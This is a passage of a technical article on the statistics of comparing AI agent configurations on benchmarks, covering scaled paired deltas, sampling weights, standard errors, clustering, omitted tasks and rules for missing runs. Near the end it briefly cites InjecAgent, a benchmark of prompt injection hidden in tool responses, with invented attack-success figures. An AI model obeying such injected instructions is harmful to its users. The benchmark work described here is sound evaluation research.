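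A small gain in ability changes a task's success rate $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that gain. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 5% or 95%. It is also the variance of a single run, which is why tasks with success rates near 50% produced most of the false gain when a developer reran only the failures. In item response theory, it measures how much information a task gives about ability, which is the reason for choosing the 30 to 70% band. Tasks in that band are therefore the best for detecting whether the agent improved, but they also most overstate the size of the improvement across the whole benchmark.

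An appendix to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* describes the relation between the two scores as approximately a straight line:

$$\text{full score}\approx\alpha\times\text{subset score}+b.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ preserves the ranking. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes $b$ but leaves $\alpha$, which is 3.5/9.9, or about 0.36, in the example.

The example assumes that the prompt acts like a general rise in ability. There is some evidence that whole harnesses do. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its language model and one for its harness. For new combinations of familiar models and harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.930, against 0.852 for predictions from each task's average solve rate and 0.949 for a model fitted to all the results. This supports the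 sum as an approximation. But AUROC measures only how well the predictions rank successes above failures, so a high value is weak evidence that a better harness raises ability equally on every task. A treatment that supplies a missing tool might help most on tasks that the baseline never solves, in which case tasks of middling difficulty would understate its effect.

### Weights that undo the selection

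The developer can run mostly middling tasks without biasing the estimate by including some easy and hard ones and weighting the results. If the developer draws 60 middling, 20 easy and 20 hard tasks at random from their groups, the unweighted average gain is 0.6 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 2.3 = +6.7 points. Weighting each group, or *stratum*, by its share of the benchmark gives 0.2 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 2.3 = +3.5 points, the correct figure.

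This is the same sum as post-stratification, described earlier, but it doesn't require assuming that measured and unmeasured tasks of one type gain equally, because the random draw within each stratum makes their gains equal on average. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a proof that the stratum-weighted average is unbiased however the tasks are divided into strata and however many are drawn from each, as long as at least one task comes from every stratum.

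The weights can also apply to individual tasks. If task $i$ has benchmark weight $w_i$ and probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the full-benchmark effect is

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i}{\pi_i}(s_{1,i}-s_{0,i}).$$

In the example, a middling task has a 60% chance of selection and stands for 1.67 tasks, while an easy or hard one has a 10% chance and stands for ten. The earlier design that reran all the baseline's failures and 60 of its 300 successes follows the same formula, with probabilities of 1 and 0.2. A subset of middling tasks alone gives every other task a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for the missing tasks. Small probabilities also make the estimate noisier. One lucky pass on a hard task changes it by 10/500, or 2 points, compared with 0.33 points for a middling task.

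Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show that ignoring unequal sampling probabilities can bias an evaluation. Using conversations in which people had rated every response, they drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed them as ordinary random samples. The bias in estimated average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

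### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Sorting tasks by difficulty normally requires past results, which a new benchmark doesn't have. Ge and colleagues predict difficulty from the problem statement, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. They turn these into numbers with a language model, either as text embeddings or as grades on questions such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The table gives the AUROC for tasks left out of the training data, using both kinds of features:

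| Benchmark | Agent's average solve rate | Task features | Model fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| **SWE-bench Pro** | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| **GSO** | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features recover between 30 and 54% of the distance from the simple baseline to the upper bound. That is good enough for forming strata, since a misplaced task makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, but not for replacing runs. Even for familiar models and harnesses, the predicted ability of a new combination was off by 0.79 on average before it had run any tasks, about twice the 0.4 gain in the example.

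Predictions can also enter the estimate directly, in a form that corrects their errors. Let $f_i$ be the predicted effect of the treatment on task $i$, fixed before the comparison. Applied to a paired delta, the method that Kawano and colleagues describe as prediction-powered inference is

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{\text{all }i}w_if_i+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i}{\pi_i}(s_{1,i}-s_{0,i}-f_i).$$

The first sum is the predicted full-benchmark effect, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors in the sample. Bad predictions can make the result noisier, but it is still right on average. The developer could calculate $f_i$ from the Rasch model, which would predict larger gains on tasks of medium difficulty. How much this helps in practice depends on how well *gains* can be predicted, and Ge and colleagues tested only predictions of success.

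### When the difficulty ratings come from older agents

A task that past agents solved half the time may be easy for the agent under test. Suppose the new agent's ability is 2.94 higher than that of the agents used to sort the tasks. It will solve the old middling tasks 95% of the time and the old hard tasks 50% of the time. The same 0.4 gain in ability now adds 1.6 points on the old middling tasks, 9.9 on the old hard ones and 0.1 on the old easy ones. The gain on the full benchmark is 4.3 points, so the middling tasks, which exaggerated gains for the older agents, understate them for the newer one.

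The evidence that older results mislead is strongest for score prediction. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. A random sample with a regression to fill in the missing results beat most of the other methods, but all of them became much less accurate for models stronger than those they were trained on. The paper's own correction, related to the inverse-probability weights above, consistently beat the plain average of a random sample, though usually not by much.

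Rankings seem to last longer. On Terminal-Bench, 51 agents joined the original 50 over three and a half months, and mid-difficulty tasks chosen using earlier entries' results ranked the later ones with a correlation of 0.975. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* warns that a large jump in capability can invalidate the chosen tasks, and such jumps do happen. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 50 OSWorld tasks from the results of nine agents that didn't include GPT-6 Astra. When they ran Astra on those tasks five times at low effort, it fully solved 42 of them every time and never fully solved six. Only two had mixed results, so there is little room for a small rise in ability to change the score. Since the subset resembles the full benchmark, running all 295 tasks might not help much.

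Outdated ratings don't bias a stratified estimate. In the example with the stronger agent, the old strata still give 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = +4.3 points. But outdated ratings waste runs, because the agent now nearly always solves 60 of the 100 sampled tasks, and only 20 come from the group with almost all the gain. A developer can update the ratings from the current baseline's own runs, but one pass can't distinguish a 50% task from a 95% task if both happened to succeed. Several baseline passes would, but they may use more runs than they save unless the developer expects to test many treatments on the same agent.

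## How uncertain the scaled estimate is

A second pass over the 100 eligible tasks would probably produce different counts from the original 25 gains and 10 regressions. With 22 gains and 13 regressions, for example, the paired delta would fall from 15 points to 9 and the scaled estimate from +3.0 to +1.8. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this chance variation. If an estimate is unbiased, a range of about two standard errors either side of it will contain the true value about 95% of the time. The range does not show whether selecting tasks by triggers or earlier failures has biased the estimate.

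### From gains and regressions to an interval

On each task, the difference between the arms is +1 for a gain, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. Let $p_+$ be the share of tasks with gains and $p_-$ the share with regressions. The average difference is $p_+-p_-$. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the average squared difference is $p_++p_-$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives the expression that Wang derives, $p_++p_--(p_+-p_-)^2$. Dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error of the paired delta:

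$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_++p_--(p_+-p_-)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.10-0.15^2}{100}}=0.057.$$

The paired delta is therefore 15 points with a standard error of 5.7. If the developer has sorted all 500 tasks, coverage is a known constant, so the standard error shrinks by the same factor as the estimate. The scaled estimate is 3.0 points with a standard error of 0.2 × 5.7 = 1.1, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2.

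Scaling doesn't make the evidence stronger. The estimate is 2.6 standard errors from zero before and after the multiplication. With 5% coverage, the same runs would give a smaller standard error, 0.3 points, but also a smaller estimate, 0.75 points.

The formula is unreliable when few tasks change. Suppose a treatment has six gains and one regression on 25 eligible tasks. The delta is +20 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 39, so the gain looks significant. But if gains and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time. The *evalci* software library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026) uses this calculation, the exact form of McNemar's test, whenever fewer than 25 tasks change. For the 25 gains and 10 regressions in the running example, the exact p-value is 0.017.

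### What the zero-effect assumption buys

Suppose the developer runs all 500 tasks once per arm, and 10% of the 400 untouched tasks flip by chance, with 20 gains and 20 regressions. The estimate is still +3.0 points. The eligible tasks contribute 100 × 0.3275 = 32.75 to the variance of the net gain, counted in tasks, and the others contribute 400 × 0.10 = 40. The standard error is √72.75 ≈ 8.5 tasks, or 1.7 points. The interval now runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points and includes zero.

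Leaving out the 400 tasks reduces the standard error from 1.7 to 1.1 but requires assuming that the library has no effect on them. The full run adds chance variation of √40, or 6.3 tasks, while the scaled estimate instead has an error equal to the library's real net effect on the 400 tasks. If that effect is larger than 6.3 tasks, or 1.6 points on those tasks, the full run has the smaller squared error on average, despite its wider interval.

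The 10% is fairly low for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified. They ran twelve configurations ten times each, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. If runs on different tasks are independent, a standard deviation of $s$ over $N$ tasks implies that a share $2Ns^2$ of the tasks flip between two passes. For 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point implies 10%, and the study's median of 1.5 points implies 22.5%.

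More reliable agents can be far less noisy. In the five runs of GPT-6 Astra by Aggarwal and colleagues, only two of the 50 desktop tasks had mixed results, and each had four successes. Two randomly chosen runs would therefore differ on 1.6% of the tasks on average. The next table varies only the noise on the 400 tasks that are not eligible in the example. The standard error of the scaled estimate is 1.1 in every row.

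| Untouched tasks that flip | Where the figure comes from | Standard error of a full run | Real effect on untouched tasks above which the full run is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.6%** | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| **5%** | Bjarnason and colleagues, lowest | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| **10%** | Running example | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| **22.5%** | Bjarnason and colleagues, median | 2.2 | 2.4 |
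| **32%** | Bjarnason and colleagues, highest | 2.5 | 2.8 |

If an agent is as consistent as Astra was on those tasks, leaving out the 400 tasks barely improves precision and is a mistake if the real effect on them is 0.6 points or more. The main reason to leave them out would then be cost.

The amount of noise also varies widely in other recent benchmarks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the overall score of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. Its reward on a single task varied more, by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but most of this variation cancelled out in the total. The noise may also come from only some of the tasks, or from runs that never finish. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 16 of 32 test points sometimes passed and sometimes failed over five runs of a mid-range model, while the other 16 had the same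 result every time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the tested combinations finished the task in some runs but not in others.

With noise of this size, detecting a small effect takes many passes over the full benchmark. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes nine passes per arm, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. By the same formula, the example's 3-point effect would take four passes per arm, or 4,000 runs in total. If the eligible tasks are as noisy as the rest, running only those 100 tasks would take one pass per arm, or 200 runs in total. Apart from rounding, the number of runs falls by a factor of $1/c^2$, which is 25 at 20% coverage. One factor of five comes from running fewer tasks, and the other from looking for a 15-point effect instead of a 3-point one.

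### This benchmark or tasks like these

The full-benchmark effect is the library's effect on 500 particular tasks. A developer shipping the library to users also wants to know whether it helps on similar tasks outside the benchmark. The standard error for the benchmark effect reflects only random variation between runs, because the tasks are fixed, while the standard error for the effect on similar tasks must also account for which tasks happened to be in the benchmark.

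Suppose the library makes 25 tasks go from always failing to always passing, and 10 go the other way, with no randomness in either arm. The effect on these 100 tasks is then exactly +15 points, with a standard error of zero for this benchmark. But another 100 tasks of the same kind might contain 20 that the library fixes and 13 that it breaks, so the standard error for tasks like these is still 5.7 points. Now suppose instead that the library raises every task's success rate by exactly 15 points. All the observed variation would then come from the runs, and the standard error would be 5.7 points both for this benchmark and for tasks like these. With one run per arm, we can't tell these two cases apart. The standard error from gains and regressions is therefore right for tasks like these but, on average, too large for this benchmark.

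Wang calls the two components *data noise*, from the choice of tasks, and *prediction noise*, from the runs. Researchers disagree about which to report. Wang argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so an interval based on prediction noise alone is a mistake. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed set as the right target when two models attempt the same published problems, because a repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Pooling repeated runs as if they were all independent attempts at one average task is an error. In a study of code evaluation that Ye cites, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as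 wide as it should have been for new ones.

Repeated runs can separate the components. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true effects $\delta_i$ across tasks, and $\sigma^2$ the run-to-run variance on a task, added over the two arms and averaged over tasks. With $n$ tasks and $K$ independent runs per arm on each, the variance of the paired delta is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\ \text{ for this benchmark},\qquad \frac{\omega^2+\sigma^2/K}{n}\ \text{ for tasks like these}.$$

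The second expression comes from Miller's framework, which treats the tasks as draws from a larger, unseen population. A second baseline pass gives a rough value for $\sigma^2$. If 25 of the 100 eligible tasks change outcome between the two passes, and the treated agent is about equally noisy, then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. The total, $\omega^2 + \sigma^2$, was 0.3275, so $\omega^2$ is about 0.08. The next table gives the standard error of the scaled estimate. Its last column also allows for the share of eligible tasks differing slightly in another set of 500.

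| Runs per arm on each eligible task | This benchmark | Tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| **5** | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| **25** | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| **Unlimited** | 0 | 0.62 |

Five runs per arm on the 100 tasks give a standard error of 0.45 points for this benchmark, compared with 1.6 for a full pass at the same cost. More repeats keep reducing the error for this benchmark. When the estimate is used to predict the gain on other tasks, repeats add little after the first several, and only adding more tasks would help.

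Adding more repeats can keep helping for longer when the two arms are very similar. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise, measured as standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. A skill library may have more uneven effects than continued training, since it can fix one task completely and leave the next unchanged, so the one-sixth ratio may not carry over.

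A developer who estimates $\omega^2$ from a few repeats has to subtract the run-to-run noise that remains in the observed differences between task averages. Wang found errors of about 70% without this correction when using five runs per question on a mathematics test. Intervals found by resampling also need correcting when there are few runs, because resampling only three runs within each task understates their variance by a third. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) uses this method to give an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for Sonnet 5.5's score on 26 fixed engineering tasks, so the interval should be about a fifth wider.

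A developer who has run only a random sample of the eligible tasks is between the two cases. In the earlier example with 300 eligible tasks and 100 measured ones, only the 200 unmeasured tasks contribute data noise, so the first term becomes $(1-100/300)\,\omega^2$. The scaled estimate of +9.0 points has a standard error of 3.3. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested predictions of how much scores vary when evaluators draw tasks from fewer sources, and found that leaving out corrections of this kind caused errors of 13 to 35%.

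### Tasks from the same repository

The formula treats every task as an independent draw. But tasks from one code repository share files, tools and conventions, so a skill that helps with one may help with many. 100 tasks from four repositories therefore tell us less about how the library would do on *other* repositories than 100 independent tasks would.

Miller's clustered formula adds up the deviations from the average within each repository before squaring them:

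$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference on task $i$ and $g$ runs over repositories. Take the four repositories from the earlier example, with 40, 20, 20 and 20 eligible tasks and net gains of 12, 1, 1 and 1, but give every task the same weight. At the average rate of 15%, the repositories would have gained 6, 3, 3 and 3, so the deviations are +6, −2, −2 and −2. The standard error is √48/100, or 6.9 points instead of 5.7, and the scaled standard error is 1.4 instead of 1.1.

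Four repositories are too few to estimate this well. The usual small-sample correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 3.18, which widens the interval to run from −1.4 to 7.4. Resampling repositories can fail badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's results on SWE-bench Verified, for samples of 40 tasks, the nominal 95% interval contained the benchmark score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one.

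Qiu instead takes the correlation within repositories from earlier results. If a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between repositories and each contributes $V$ tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$. For the 129 public submissions that Qiu studied, the median $\rho$ was 0.034. With 25 tasks from each of four repositories, that would raise the scaled standard error from 1.1 to 1.5. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median $\rho$ fell to 0.012, which would raise it only to 1.3. Pairing also removes shared difficulty, so the smaller $\rho$ may be the better estimate for a paired delta. But Qiu measured scores, not treatment effects, and the effects of a library written for one repository could be much more clustered.

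Clustering is far stronger when an evaluator makes many variants of the same task. On GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates of school mathematics problems with new details, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A developer who tests a spreadsheet skill on ten variants of each of ten tasks should expect a similar effect.

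For the fixed benchmark, none of this applies if the developer has run every eligible task, because a rerun would use the same repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) matches three ways of resampling tasks to different assumptions about where new tasks would come from. Together with the resampling of runs described above, they cover the main choices:

| Question | What varies | What to resample |
|---|---|---|
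| **These exact tasks** | Runs | Runs within each task |
| **New tasks, same repositories in the same proportions** | Runs and tasks | Tasks within each repository |
| **New tasks, drawn independently** | Runs, tasks and their mix | Tasks from the whole pool |
| **New repositories** | Runs, tasks and repositories | Whole repositories |

### When coverage is an estimate

Checking eligibility can require someone to open a task's files and read its grading code, which may be too slow for a large benchmark. Suppose the 15-point delta comes from 100 tasks that the developer already knew to be eligible, and the benchmark has thousands of unsorted tasks. The developer audits 100 of these at random and finds 20 eligible. Coverage is then 20% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}$, or 4 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their product is approximately

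$$\sqrt{c^2\,\text{SE}(\Delta_E)^2+\Delta_E^2\,\text{SE}(c)^2}=\sqrt{(0.2\times5.7)^2+(15\times0.04)^2}\approx1.3\text{ points}.$$

The interval widens modestly, from 0.8–5.2 to about 0.5–5.5, in exchange for not having to sort the whole benchmark. This interval assumes that the 100 known tasks are typical of the benchmark's eligible tasks. The developer could avoid that assumption by running only the 20 eligible tasks from the audit, but with the same rates of gains and regressions, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Uncertainty about coverage matters most when the delta is large. It does not affect whether the effect is zero, because zero multiplied by any coverage is zero.

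### Variance reduction in online experiments

Web companies often gain much more precision than the developer in the example by leaving out untouched data. Deng and colleagues' rule of thumb is that analysing only triggered users multiplies the variance by the trigger rate, so a 5% rate reduces it about twentyfold. The rule applies when triggered and untriggered users are about equally variable. With agents, pairing has already removed most of the variation on untouched tasks. In the example, untouched tasks flip 10% of the time, while 35% of the eligible tasks change. The variance therefore falls by a factor of 2.2 at 20% coverage, where the rule would give 5, and by about 7 at 5% coverage, where it would give 20.

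Using the correct dilution formula doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. Deng and Hu compared three methods on Bing experiments with 28 to 40 million users each. The metric was the share of a user's search sessions that ended successfully, averaged over users. The table gives the reduction in variance relative to a plain comparison of all users, counting every session after a user first met the feature as triggered:

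| Users who met the feature | Exact dilution formula | Exact formula with covariates | Plain comparison with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5.3%** | 88.6% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| **33.5%** | −17.1% | 84.8% | 78.6% |
| **65.2%** | −49.5% | 61.5% | 36.0% |

The negative figures mean that the formula increased the variance, by 17% and 49%. It multiplies each user's success rate by that user's share of triggered sessions, and at high trigger rates this share varies so much between users that it adds more noise than the formula removes. A paired agent comparison is less exposed to this problem. When a treatment affects some of a task's subtasks, the formula multiplies the share of affected subtasks by the difference between the two arms on that task, which is often zero.

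The methods with covariates use the untouched data to correct the estimate instead of discarding it. If the treatment has no effect on the untouched part, any difference there between the two groups is due to chance, and users who were lucky there were probably also lucky elsewhere. Deng and Hu subtract a multiple of that difference:

$$\hat\Delta^*=\hat\Delta_{\text{all}}-\theta\,\hat\Delta_{\text{untouched}},$$

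where both terms are contributions to the overall effect and $\theta$ is chosen to minimise the variance. For metrics that add up over visits, $\theta=1$ gives the ordinary dilution formula, which is therefore a special case and usually not the best one.

For an agent benchmark, $\theta=0$ gives the full-run estimate and $\theta=1$ gives the scaled estimate. If runs on different tasks are independent, noise on the untouched tasks is unrelated to noise on the eligible ones, so $\theta=1$ is the most precise choice. An exception would be a disturbance that affects many tasks in one arm, such as a slow server that causes timeouts, because the untouched tasks would then show how much it changed the scores. A developer who only half trusts the zero-effect assumption could use $\theta=0.5$, which in the example gives a standard error of 1.3 points and half the bias of the scaled estimate.

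*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) also covers checking triggers on only a sample, in this case in online experiments. A retailer tests new models for ordering the images on product pages, and a visit is triggered if the old and new models would order the images differently. Running both models on every visit to check this would cost tens of millions of dollars. The researchers instead checked 10 to 70 visits per product and estimated how the outcome depended on each product's trigger rate. Over 92 treatments, the average standard error fell by 36%, about as much as it would with two and a half times the traffic, and the number of significant effects rose from 21 to 31.

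Estimating trigger rates from a sample of visits biases the estimated effect towards zero. A product whose true trigger rate is 10% may show 0% or 30% in ten visits, and these errors flatten the estimated relation between triggers and outcomes. Das and colleagues prove that with $m$ checked visits per product, the bias is less than $1/(m-1)$ of the effect of a triggered visit. When triggers are rare, this limit can be a large share of the average effect. If a fifth of visits trigger, it is more than half of the average effect when $m$ is 10 and about 7% when $m$ is 70. They found no significant difference between the new estimates and the plain ones, and the 95% intervals overlapped for 91 of the 92 treatments. But a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed, because the plain intervals were wide and the two estimates had the same sign for only 70 treatments. An agent developer would risk the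 same bias by estimating each task's trigger rate from a few pilot runs and fitting the gains to those rates. Multiplying a paired delta by an audited coverage avoids this bias, because errors in a randomly sampled coverage are as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

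## How to report a scaled result

The developer has an estimate, an interval and several assumptions, but most readers will remember only one number. Evaluators face a simpler version of this reporting problem when some of a benchmark's tasks won't run on their machines, and how they handle it is a good guide to what readers need to know.

### Four denominators for one benchmark

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, covering only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 in a footnote and says they "could not run on our infrastructure". A note under a chart in the same post gives a slightly different reason, that the solutions to those tasks did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. The general announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5*, calls the 477 tasks a fixed subset, so OpenAI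 did not choose them afresh for each model.

Other evaluators left out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which the research organisation documents its own runs of the benchmark, gives these figures:

| Evaluation | Tasks scored | Tasks omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, GPT-5** | 477 | 23 | 4.6% |
| **Epoch AI** | 484 | 16 | 3.2% |
| **Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 489 | 11 | 2.2% |
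| **Anthropic, later models** | 500 | 0 | 0% |

Epoch AI found that tasks typically failed to run because their tests needed network access or because a repository version was incompatible with the software specified for it. These causes have nothing to do with the agent, so omitting these tasks is much safer than dropping tasks after seeing results. But the omitted tasks could still be easier or harder than the rest.

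GPT-5's 74.9% corresponds to about 357 solved tasks out of 477. No whole number out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so the score is presumably an average over several runs. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 357.3/500, or 71.5%. If it had solved all of them, the score would be 380.3/500, or 76.1%. The published score is nearer the top of this range because, at a score of about 75%, a failed task lowers the average more than a solved task raises it.

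Neither extreme is likely. Epoch AI checked its own 16 exclusions against a public leaderboard on which GPT-5 Mini had attempted all 500 tasks. Leaving out the 16 would have changed that model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that it solved about ten of them, close to its usual rate. The largest possible change is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, since agents on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once. GPT-5's full score would be a point or more below 74.9% only if it solved no more than 53% of its 23 missing tasks.

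Epoch AI's check covers one model's score, but a developer testing a treatment needs the difference between two arms. OpenAI also scored its earlier model o3 on the 477 tasks, at 69.1%, so GPT-5 led by 5.8 points. If we calculate the worst and best cases for the missing tasks as we did earlier for the skill library, GPT-5's lead on all 500 is between 0.9 and 10.1 points. GPT-5 would stay ahead whatever the results on the missing tasks, if we treat the observed scores as exact.

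For a narrow treatment, the number of omitted tasks that are eligible also matters. Seven of the 23 tasks OpenAI omitted come from the plotting library Matplotlib, so a set of plotting skills could lose a noticeable part of its eligible tasks. In the running example, omitting 23 tasks would raise coverage from 20.0% to 21.0% if none of them were eligible and lower it to 16.1% if all of them were. Other evaluators can use OpenAI's list of task names to calculate this effect. The list also makes it easier to compare results across teams. If one team omits 23 tasks and another omits 11, they still share at least 466, and anyone with both teams' results by task can compare them on those shared tasks.

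OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of problems much larger than 23 missing tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious defects, such as tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which indicates that the models had seen those tasks in training.

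Defective tasks also affect a scaled estimate, because a task that neither arm can pass has an effect of zero but still counts in the denominator. If neither arm could pass any of the 82 defective tasks, the library's net gain of 15 tasks would be +3.6 points on the remaining 418, compared with +3.0 on all 500. Both figures are legitimate if the developer states the denominator and settles the list of defective tasks before seeing the treated arm's results.

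### Missing and invalid runs

Results can also be missing from a comparison, for example when a container doesn't start or a grader can't reach a verdict. The evaluator can rerun the task, exclude the pair of runs from the comparison, or count the missing result as a failure.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of server and network repairs, retries a run without recording a score if the environment fails before the agent takes control. After that point, every attempt counts. The grader still scores a run that times out, and an attempt gets zero if the agent damages its environment so badly that the grader can't run. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

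Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, test agents that delegate work to other agents and receive the results while still busy. When infrastructure fails, Zeng and colleagues rerun the task and replace the old result, so the denominator doesn't grow. But if an agent ends a run before receiving the result it was supposed to respond to, it scores zero for that response. They acknowledge that these zeros don't distinguish stopping early from responding badly. In their manual audit of 405 runs, the automatic grader agreed with people on 96.6% of the items, and every disagreement came from an infrastructure failure, so such failures can easily look like mistakes by the agent.

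In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) test personal assistants in a simulated world of businesses and people. If the simulated world fails, they rerun the task and replace the result. They exclude runs that the graders can't settle and 32 runs in which a mistake by the simulated user changed the grade.

The two arms can then have different denominators. Olieslagers and colleagues ran their own assistant, Fo, with and without guardrails, which are checks that can stop an action before it happens. Sixty tasks contained a trap, such as a chance to email someone the user had not approved. With three runs per task, each arm should have 180 results. There were 10 violations in 172 usable runs with guardrails, and 20 in 173 without them. The share of runs without a violation was 94.2% with guardrails and 88.4% without, a difference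 of 5.8 points. If all eight missing runs with guardrails were violations and none of the seven without guardrails were, the shares would be 90.0% and 88.9%. The missing runs can't reverse the result, but they could remove most of the difference. The study's interval for the guardrails' effect, −0.6 to 13.9 points, already includes zero.

Zhang reports that the evaluation of SkillApt, the system that decides whether loading a skill is worthwhile, drops both runs in a pair if either arm has an infrastructure failure. Two persistent timeouts in the arm without skills reduced the 113 pairs to 111. With only two pairs missing, excluding them can change the result by at most about two points.

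The rule matters more when the treatment causes the missing runs. Suppose that, in five of the ten regressions in the running example, the treated agent hit the time limit because it spent too long reading skills. Suppose also that it would pass three of those five tasks on a second attempt. The three rules then give different gains from the same first set of runs:

| Rule for the five timeouts | Paired delta | Scaled estimate |
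|---|---|---|
| **Count as failures** | 15/100 = +15.0 points | +3.0 points |
| **Rerun and replace** | 18/100 = +18.0 | +3.6 |
| **Exclude the pairs** | 20/95 = +21.1 | +4.2 |

Counting the timeouts as failures is correct because anyone who installs the library will get them too. Rerunning would give the treated agent a second attempt that the baseline never had, and excluding the pairs would remove half of the regressions. If a server outage had caused the five failures instead, rerunning would be correct. The evaluator should establish the cause from the logs, preferably without knowing which arm each log came from, and apply the same rule to both arms.

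Changing the denominator can even reverse the sign of an effect. Zhang gives the example of InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's response. It has two attack success rates with the same numerator. ASR-all divides the number of successful attacks by all test cases, while ASR-valid divides it only by the cases in which the agent produced a valid output. Suppose a developer fixes a formatting problem, with these invented results:

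| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Test cases** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Valid outputs** | 600 | 900 |
| **Successful attacks** | 150 | 180 |
| **ASR-valid** | 25% | 20% |
| **ASR-all** | 15% | 18% |

After the fix, the agent looks safer by ASR-valid but less safe by ASR-all. ASR-all is ASR-valid multiplied by the share of valid outputs, so it has the same form as the scaling formula. The difference is that the fix changed the share of valid outputs, while the treatment can't change coverage because the developer settles eligibility before any run. If a report gives both the numerator and the denominator for each arm, readers can calculate either rate.

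### What a report has to specify

Clinical trials have similar problems when patients stop taking a drug or switch to another one. Zhang borrows a structure from ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on the statistics of such trials. It requires researchers to specify five attributes of each *estimand*, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. For the skill library, they could be:

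| Attribute | Running example |
|---|---|
| **Population** | The benchmark's 500 tasks, equally weighted |
| **Treatment** | Installing the library, compared with no library, with the same model, harness and limits |
| **Outcome variable** | Pass or fail under the benchmark's own tests |
| **Intercurrent events** (events during a run that affect its outcome or meaning) | Keep runs in which the agent opens no skill; count timeouts as failures; rerun after server outages |
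| **Summary measure** | Difference in expected success rate, in points |

If the first row is changed from the 500 tasks to the 100 eligible ones, the estimate changes from +3.0 to +15.0 points, even though the other four rows stay the same. Both numbers can be correct because they describe different populations. If a report gives only "the effect of the library", readers have to guess which population the estimate covers.

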